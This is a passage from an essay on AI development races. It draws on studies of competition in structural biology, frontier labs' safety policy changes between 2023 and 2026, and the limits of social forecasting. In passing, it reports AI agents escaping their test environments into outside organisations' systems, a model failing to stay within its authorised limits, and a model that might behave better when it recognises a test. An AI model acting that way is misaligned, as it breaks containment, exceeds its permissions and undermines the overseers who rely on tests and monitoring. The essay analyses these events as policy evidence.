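Difficulty may still explain some of the decline, since quality falls by 0.26 even in the structural genomics groups. Alternatively, those groups may compete a little too, in which case the gap of 0.39 understates the effect of competition. The comparison also assumes that hidden difficulty affects both kinds of group equally, which is plausible but not certain, because the structural genomics groups mostly chose smaller and less studied proteins.

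The structural genomics groups also finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote papers. Anyone who judged care by time alone would have concluded that these groups were less careful than the others.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or may have expected to do nearly the same work in less time. The effect on time appeared in every field surveyed, from ecology to social psychology, and the effect on checks appeared in most of them.

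### What second place costs

In the formula, haste depends on how much less the runner-up receives, which the same two economists measured in a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025). They followed 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either result became public. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations, or 44 percent of the pair's total. This split is far from the winner-take-all outcome that many race models assume.

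Scientists greatly overestimate both the risk and the harm of losing a race. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. Some of the fear is justified, because scientists who lost a race also received about 20 percent fewer citations for their later work, and the loss was larger for beginners.

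An example with made-up numbers shows how much these beliefs could matter. Suppose quality after $m$ years is $m/(1+m)$, credit loses 5 percent of its value a year, and a rival certainly exists and started within a year of the scientist. The formula then gives:

| Runner-up's credit compared with the winner's | Years of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 79%, as measured | 2.0 | 0.67 |
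| 41%, as scientists expect | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.37 |

In this example, the scientists' exaggerated fear of losing halves the time they spend. A forecaster whose model used the true penalty for coming second would predict far more care than the scientists take. To forecast AI development, the forecaster would need to know what developers believe about coming second, and those beliefs could be just as wrong.

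Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) reach a similar conclusion about rewards in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. Their evolutionary model simulates scientists who choose how much data to collect. When being first brings a large reward, the population shifts towards smaller and less reliable studies, but the shift is weaker when second place is better rewarded.

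Structural biologists once avoided many of these races. By informal custom, when one team had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let that team solve the structure. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. This is only one case, but it suggests that agreements like the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be easier to keep while there are few competitors and many prizes left to win.

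### Forty-five experiments on one question

A single experiment can give a misleading picture of the effects of competition, even if it is large and well run. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They selected designs at random, ran 45 of them online, and randomly assigned 18,123 people among them.

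Each design had a version with competition and one without. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else. The measure of immoral behaviour was how much they exaggerated. In another design, participants did a tedious task, with or without a prize for the best performer, and then decided how much money to give to charity.

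On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time. But the true effect varied from design to design, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly twice the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, however many people took part.

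Huber and colleagues give a 95 percent range of −0.48 to 0.31 for the effect of competition in one randomly chosen design with about 400 participants. A researcher who ran only that design could find that competition makes people behave worse, better or no differently, and each finding could be accurate for that game. The experiment in which people raced for £2 also used only one design, so another team's version of an AI race might well produce a different pattern.

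Huber and colleagues could not predict which designs would produce harm. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result, and three broad features of the designs explained at most about 6 percent of the variation. One of these features was whether behaving badly helped a participant win, and the central assumption of most race models is that it does. With only 45 designs, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

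Hill and Stein's survey has a similar limitation. They asked more than 8,000 researchers in many fields the same questions, so the result isn't specific to structural biologists, but it might depend on the questions. Their case is stronger than a single experiment because the archive records what people did when their own careers were at stake, and those records support the same conclusion as the survey.

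### Testing an AI race the same way

According to Hill and Stein, another field should show similar results if its researchers agree on which projects are valuable, losing the race does the loser real harm, and less time means worse work. AI developers probably meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain, since better tools can also shorten testing.

Even if all three hold, there are too few AI developers to measure the effect in the same way. Hill and Stein had over 16,000 structures from ordinary laboratories. With only 50, the margin of error on their main result would have been about 18 times as large, and a difference of 0.67 could easily have been chance. They would have needed about 90 structures for that difference to reach statistical significance, and about 900 for the comparison with structural genomics groups. A handful of AI companies might release 90 models in a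 few years, but those models would be far less comparable than proteins, and models from the same company would resemble one another.

Researchers would also need some projects with little competition, such as work on obscure proteins in structural biology. Leading AI developers are mostly pursuing the same prize and already know who their rivals are, so the chance of having a rival barely varies. It might work better to compare products within a company, some with many competitors and some with few. Researchers could also use changes in how close the nearest rival is, since the formula predicts more haste when $\Delta$ is small.

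The AI equivalent of a structural genomics group would be a laboratory that builds equally advanced systems without trying to be first. None of the leading developers fits that description. Without such a laboratory for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a company cut its testing because of a rival or because its systems had become harder to test.

The quality scores may be the easiest part to copy for AI. An independent body could run the same safety tests on every model whose files are still available, old or new, as the Protein Data Bank did with its older structures. But the measures of AI developers' safety effort are disputed, while crystallographers broadly agree on what a good structure is. A model might also recognise a well-known test and behave better during it.

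Later teams also repaired much of the damage from haste, which nobody could do after a catastrophe caused by AI. They solved many of the rushed proteins again, and their best versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, though the upper figure counts every repeated structure, whatever the reason for it.

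A scientist who rushes a protein structure loses some credit but doesn't endanger anyone, while an AI developer that rushes might destroy its own company along with much else. The risk to itself should make the developer more careful, but if it ignores other people's losses, it will still take less care than the full danger warrants. It isn't obvious whether AI developers will be more or less careful than crystallographers, and the protein data can't settle the question because rushing a structure creates no comparable danger.

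## What frontier developers did between 2023 and 2026

Outsiders have to piece together a record of AI developers' work from company policies, press reports, safety ratings and, since the summer of 2026, a series of pauses. Most of the record comes from the companies themselves, because no archive scores their work the way the Protein Data Bank scores protein structures.

### Staff, compute and testing time

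Companies disclose very little about how many people or how much computing power they devote to safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, makes the chief executive or a deputy responsible for providing resources for the work but does not specify an amount.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing method included using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do before judging how dangerous it is. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from an attacker, which could take more or less than 1 percent. Outsiders therefore lost a number they might have checked, and they could not tell from the change whether Anthropic was doing less elicitation.

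The same revision changed how often Anthropic fully assesses its models, from every three months to every six months or every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic says the three-month schedule made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That is plausible, but a company that simply wanted to go faster might make the same change.

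When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, The Decoder cited recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI says in the framework that it can now release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep up, with occasional in-depth tests to check the automated ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviews got shorter because the tools improved or because OpenAI skipped checks.

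### Looser and stricter at once

Written policies are easier to follow over time. These are some of the main changes that the two companies made to theirs:

| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full assessments less often; no fixed share of compute for elicitation | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them; persuasion no longer in the framework | Self-improvement gets its own category; new reports on safeguards |
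| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No unconditional pledge to pause | Risk reports every three to six months, with some outside review |

Some of these entries are debatable. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's change on persuasion as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI says it will handle the risk through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

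Readers could cite the third column as evidence that competition erodes safety, or the fourth as evidence for the opposite view. In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave up a rule about when it must stop and took on rules about what it must publish, so the entries for that month don't balance out.

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the first version in September 2023 and February 2026, and four more times by 8 July 2026. A forecast of how the company will behave under it may therefore be out of date within weeks.

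### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of the changes tie a company's safety rules to the conduct of its competitors. OpenAI may now lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

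In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams slide from complete safety down to one-half because each does best by being somewhat less careful than the other. A company that keeps its promise to stay more careful than its least careful rival can't start such a slide, and can only follow a rival down to a level slightly above the rival's.

A careless rival can also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews. When the company's safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. Doing so could lower the standard without the public announcement that the clause on rivals requires.

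According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation of the change.

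Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its rule change was therefore a response to what it expected rivals to do. Structural biologists likewise hurry because of rivals they only suspect. A forecaster who looked only at what competitors had done would have had no reason to predict the change.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a promise to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its close competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

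Both promises closely resemble strategies in the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a leader's safety is $\Delta/e$, so it rises with the lead, $\Delta$. In the evolutionary game, a Conditionally Safe developer matches careful competitors. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the 2013 model predicts the least caution from a leader.

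### A company's own estimate of the gap

Normally nobody can observe how much a developer neglects safety, but Anthropic's policy comes unusually close to describing it. For each of four dangerous capabilities, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, alongside what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, but that it would follow something like them if it had a significant lead.

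The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations varies with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could sabotage the company's work. For AI that could help expert teams create far deadlier weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its present ones but recommends a higher standard that would hold against well-resourced attackers. For AI that could automate research, it recommends protection against the most capable states and against a developer's own executives. It expects to lead the industry in this area but can't guarantee how safe such systems would be.

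By this account, competition reduces safety most where the danger is greatest and least where the danger is already familiar. No model in the previous sections predicts that pattern, because each represents safety as a single quantity. These are only plans, however. Anthropic might do more than it promises, or, even with a comfortable lead, it might follow the recommendations less faithfully than it expects. Some of the gap may also come from not knowing how to meet the higher standard, a problem that would exist even without rivals.

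### Safety ratings

Outside ratings cover more companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers using public information and the companies' survey answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the highest scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C). The next table compares this edition with the ranks Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the companies that didn't answer the new survey.

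| Company | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Failing grade, July 2026 | Answered the July survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Top three | 1 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Top three | 2 | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Top three | 3 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 or 6 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 8 | 5 or 6 | No | No |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | Yes | No |
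| Mistral | Not rated | 9 | Yes | No |

The grades appear to support the claim that laggards take more risk, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are usually among the leaders in capability and also lead in safety. But low grades may partly reflect not answering the survey. All three companies with failing grades had left it unanswered, and the five that answered it all passed. Mistral also objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models for anyone to download and modify.

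Meta is a counterexample, because it trailed the leaders and still rose two places in seven months. It may have become more careful, or it may only have documented its precautions better. The leaders were graded C+ or C in both editions, so the ratings show no clear change among them during a period of rapid technical progress.

The grades combine testing with governance and openness, and they don't measure how safely any particular model behaves. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and its president, Max Tegmark, blames the low grades on a lack of regulation.

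The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute notes that the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also sought defence work.

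### The pauses of 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, only to a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at exposing security weaknesses. From 12 to 30 June, the United States government stopped the company from releasing Mythos to foreigners. Release dates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish Anthropic's caution from the government's.

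In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the environments meant to contain them and into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then slowed some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026), the company stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

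In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. Those evaluations are safety work, so anyone who measured caution by the number of tests would have recorded this restraint as neglect.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of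 Google DeepMind among the supporters, and mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments at that point were about evaluators, which are a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security. If Meta did delay for that reason, it did so without an agreement, which the prisoner's dilemma would not predict.

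OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after another incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September. During the pause, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

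These pauses fit the definition of pacing, because OpenAI chose to stop work it could have continued and used the time to strengthen its defences. They were also short, and the two training pauses totalled about 25 days. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, falling 11 days behind would worsen the odds by about 3 percent. A company could easily accept that loss to repair its security and still refuse to give up a six-month lead.

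OpenAI may also have been following a rule it already had. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the company said it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. If the rule caused the August pause, a policy written during a race restrained a leading developer even when complying meant pausing development. But the incidents or the publicity may have caused the pause instead, in which case the policy may have made no difference.

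### The accord and what followed

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its terms. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board then review those arrangements. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

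OpenAI had resumed frontier training two days after the signing, which it disclosed on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had first tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI therefore ended the pause once it was satisfied with its own repairs, without waiting for rivals to stop or for the accord's audits to begin.

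On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to have held the first meeting of a board committee. An observer can check each of these commitments, which was not possible with the accord alone. None of them concerns the speed of development, so the companies could meet every deadline and still race as before.

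### Predictions made before the events

The table compares this record with predictions published beforehand. It leaves out Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's because both appeared after the main events they would have to explain.

| Prediction | Source and date | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rivals mean less safety | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013; Han and colleagues, 2019 | More companies built frontier models, and four leading ones weakened pause commitments; some testing became broader | Right direction for commitments, unclear for safety work as a whole |
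| A leader takes more care when its lead is larger | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Anthropic's 2026 policy promises delay if it has a significant lead | Fits the written policy; conduct untested |
| Laggards take more risk | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013, for teams that can't see each other's strength | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades; Meta improved and delayed a model | Partly right |
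| Rivals copy each other | Han and colleagues, 2019, as an assumption | Shared reporting practices, rules tied to rivals, reversed military bans, matching pledges | Right, though common causes may explain some of it |
| Non-fatal disasters will not slow a race | Tan, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work for weeks; OpenAI then resumed | Wrong about brief slowing; open on whether anything will stop the race |
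| A larger shared hazard makes restraint easier to sustain | Abraham and colleagues, 2025 | The same pauses, and wide support for pacing | Right direction so far; nothing lasting yet |

The timing fits the prediction that more rivals lead to more safety neglect. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions the growing number of laboratories with frontier models, and companies weakened their commitments over the following year. But the systems also became more capable and more profitable over the same period, and either change could have made a pause harder to promise. Broader testing is evidence against the prediction. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a wider set of tests and works with outside testers.

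Low-ranked companies look careless in the ratings, but the incidents that led to the pauses came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rank highest. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which the danger depends on how much care the winner takes, and a leader with a narrow lead takes little. It is also possible that the leaders had systems capable of causing such incidents and looked harder for them, while laggards missed any incidents of their own by not checking their logs.

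The evidence for copying is the most direct, because OpenAI acknowledges some of it. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. So companies copy good practice as well as haste. In Han and colleagues' game, developers copy whoever earns more, but it's hard to see how a reporting format would raise a company's earnings. Companies may instead be copying whatever protects them from criticism. Copying also has limits. According to AFP's report on the ratings, carried by NDTV, the Pentagon banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, so at least one company accepted a penalty rather than conform fully.

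Tan's prediction deserves the most attention because it was the riskiest, contradicting what many people expected. The incidents of 2026 were far milder than the disasters Tan had in mind, but they still led two leading developers to stop some of their work. This is evidence against the claim that accidents don't slow a race at all, though it is so far consistent with the weaker claim that they don't stop one.

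Tan's algebra may also explain the pauses. A shared disaster cancels out of the comparison between leading and following because it harms both sides equally. The 2026 incidents mainly hurt the companies responsible, which had to answer to investigators, customers and the organisations their agents had entered. In the earlier example, leading was better than following when AGI was worth more than 12.5. If the leader also expects to lose 6 through penalties and damaged trust, and the follower does not, that threshold rises to $(10 + 6)/0.8 = 20$. So an accident can slow a race in Tan's model if its cause is easy to trace. The pauses therefore give less support to Abraham and colleagues' prediction, which concerns fear of a danger that everyone shares.

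None of the six predictions includes a date or a size to compare with the record. Random guessing would get about half of the directions right, and someone who had read none of the models could have guessed most of them.

### Other explanations for the same record

Nine rated companies are too few for statistical analysis, and they don't act independently. If OpenAI and Anthropic each add a clause about rivals, the clauses may be separate responses to competitive pressure, or one company may have copied the other.

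The companies also supply most of the evidence. OpenAI decided when its systems were secure enough to resume training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. The evidence would be considerably better if outside evaluators had permanent access and were free to publish what they saw.

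Regulation may also explain some of the developers' safety work and documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, so some of the company's safety work would probably exist even if it had no rivals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. A company that slowed down in the autumn of 2026 may have done so mainly because of legal risk.

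Security and reputation both give a developer selfish reasons to pause. Agents that can get out of a test environment can also damage the company's own systems or expose its secrets, and businesses are unlikely to buy agents that might break into their suppliers. Either motive would lead a company to pause even if it had no competitors and cared nothing about catastrophe. To separate these motives from fear of a shared disaster, a researcher would need a case in which the danger fell entirely on outsiders and nobody could trace it to the developer.

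The theory may also have influenced the behavior it describes. Anthropic justifies its 2026 policy as a response to a "collective action problem", and both Anthropic and OpenAI write of avoiding a "race to the bottom". Those ideas were common in academic work on AI races years earlier. If the people who write company policies reason with the same models that researchers use to predict those policies, a match between policy and model is weaker evidence that the model correctly describes how developers behave under pressure.

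## How well social outcomes have been forecast

The race models predicted which way AI developers' behaviour would change, but not by how much or when. Whether that is a poor record depends on how well anyone forecasts what people and organisations will do. Researchers have run several large tests of this. There is also an older theoretical argument that some group behaviour is hard to predict even if the forecaster knows nearly everything about the group's members.

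### A riot of a hundred, or of one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Two rioters bring in the third, and eventually all 100 join. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

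The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and 99 of the 100 people are the same. Yet a newspaper would probably describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower, and $r_t$ is the share rioting at step $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. The jump doesn't need a neat row of thresholds with one missing. Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As the thresholds become more spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

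Chance can have the same effect. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. About 37 percent of the crowds will have nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent will have one such person but nobody ready to follow. More than half of the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, and a researcher comparing the quiet days with the violent ones might find no differences between them.

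AI companies that would slow down only if enough others did are in a similar position. Here are four made-up groups of six companies, where a threshold is the number of others that must slow down first:

| Thresholds | Average | Companies that slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last group is the most eager to slow down, yet none of its members does. An observer watching six companies race could easily conclude that none of them wanted to stop. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes something like a threshold, because one of its two promises to delay applies only if all its close competitors can already show that they have contained the risk. If all six companies made only that promise, each would have a threshold of 5, so none would go first.

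Some rivals may also influence a laboratory more than others, since it probably watches its nearest competitor most closely. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person who will riot only if 50 percent of the crowd does sees 48 of 100 people rioting. If 15 of the person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. When Granovetter's colleagues added friendships to simulations of the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one.

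### Why a handful of companies is harder than a crowd

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them make mistakes. A person with threshold $T$, when $L$ percent of the group is active, joins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m(T-L)}}.$$

With $m = 0.2$, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level still has a 12 percent chance of joining, while someone 20 points above it has about a 2 percent chance. People can also drop out again. This randomness makes large groups more predictable, because sooner or later someone joins early by chance and fills a gap in the thresholds that would have stopped others from joining.

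The next table shows how much participation varied between groups drawn from the same population, near Granovetter's critical point. The figures are standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Group size | Exact thresholds | Thresholds with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 42 | Near 0 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 0 |

The groups of 100 and 1,000 reliably end with everyone taking part. Groups of ten remain hard to predict, because a small group has wider gaps between its members' thresholds and fewer people who might join by chance and close those gaps. Macy and Evtushenko don't discuss companies, but the number of frontier AI developers is much closer to ten than to 100.

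The accidental starters in the simulations roughly resemble what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after their agents escaped. A company that stops to repair its security might prompt others with low thresholds to stop too, even if it didn't intend to lead a slowdown. In the simulations, such accidents sometimes start a cascade that would otherwise have failed, and they never stop one that would have succeeded.

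These results come from mathematics and simulation. They show that prediction can fail for this reason, but not how often it does.

### Thousands of facts about each family

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams received data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits up to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received the outcomes for half of the families and submitted predictions for the rest. This is easier than forecasting, because the teams could learn from what had already happened to similar families when the child was 15.

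The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 reduces the typical error by about 11 percent compared with guessing the average, and 0.05 reduces it by less than 3 percent. A simple model with four variables (the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome) did only slightly worse than the best entry, and better than many others.

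The poor predictions are hard to blame on the teams, because their methods differed widely and yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Combining the predictions didn't help much. The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. For evictions and layoffs, the errors were large where the event happened and small where it didn't. A voluntary pause by a leading AI developer is the same sort of event. A model that predicts no pause every month will have an excellent record until a pause happens, which is when an accurate forecast is needed.

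Researchers had published more than 750 papers using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest that the understanding in those papers could be poor, correct but incomplete, or of a kind that prediction doesn't measure. The last possibility matters for the race models too, because someone can be right that rivalry reduces safety work without being able to predict which company will cut its testing or when.

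### Social scientists against simple rules

The Fragile Families teams were predicting outcomes for individual families, and whole populations might be easier to predict. The Forecasting Collaborative, a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, asked social scientists for monthly forecasts of 12 trends in the United States (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). These included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the year from May 2020.

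The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three rules that use no social science: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past), and a straight trend line. The scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 trends, explicit bias about gender and careers. They were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four trends.

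The forecasts began in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year was unusually hard to predict. Six months later, 120 teams forecast the remaining months with newer data. This time the scientists beat all three rules on five of the trends, but their error for political polarisation was about twice that of the straight line. Only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second, which suggests that much of the early success was luck.

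Teams were more accurate if they had published on the subject, combined several disciplines, used past data and kept their models simple. Someone modelling an AI race could do the last two fairly easily.

### Deaths in war

Armed conflict resembles an AI race more closely, because organised rivals respond to each other and the worst outcomes are rare. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has held two forecasting contests. In the first, described in *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022), entrants forecast whether violence in Africa would rise or fall between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. The models were especially poor at anticipating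 violence in places that had been peaceful. According to PRIO, though, a forecast combining the models was significantly better than the average single model.

Entrants in the second contest had to give probabilities instead of single numbers. An average leaves out too much when most months are quiet, and in this data 87 percent of monthly figures for countries and 99 percent of those for small map squares are zero. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths has the same average as an 80 percent chance of one death and a 20 percent chance of two, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

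The main score measures how far the forecast probabilities are from what happened. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer and $y$ is the true number, the score is

$$\int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Hegre and colleagues compare a forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101 with another who gives even chances of none and 120. If nobody dies, they score about 1 and 30. If 101 people die, they score about 82 and 30. The confident forecaster does better in the long run unless violence on that scale comes in more than about 36 percent of months. Researchers could score forecasts of how long an AI company will delay a release in the same way.

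Thirteen teams entered, with methods that included neural networks and topics extracted from news reports. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025. After the contest had started, the organisers added a benchmark called Conflictology, which treats each of a place's monthly death tolls from the previous 12 months as equally likely to recur (*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, 2025). In interim standings from February 2025, PRIO ranked Conflictology first for both countries and map squares. Several models were close behind, and months of the contest had yet to be scored.

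A similar benchmark for AI developers would predict that a company will do next quarter what it did in a randomly chosen month of the past year. A race model would need to beat a benchmark like this to show predictive power.
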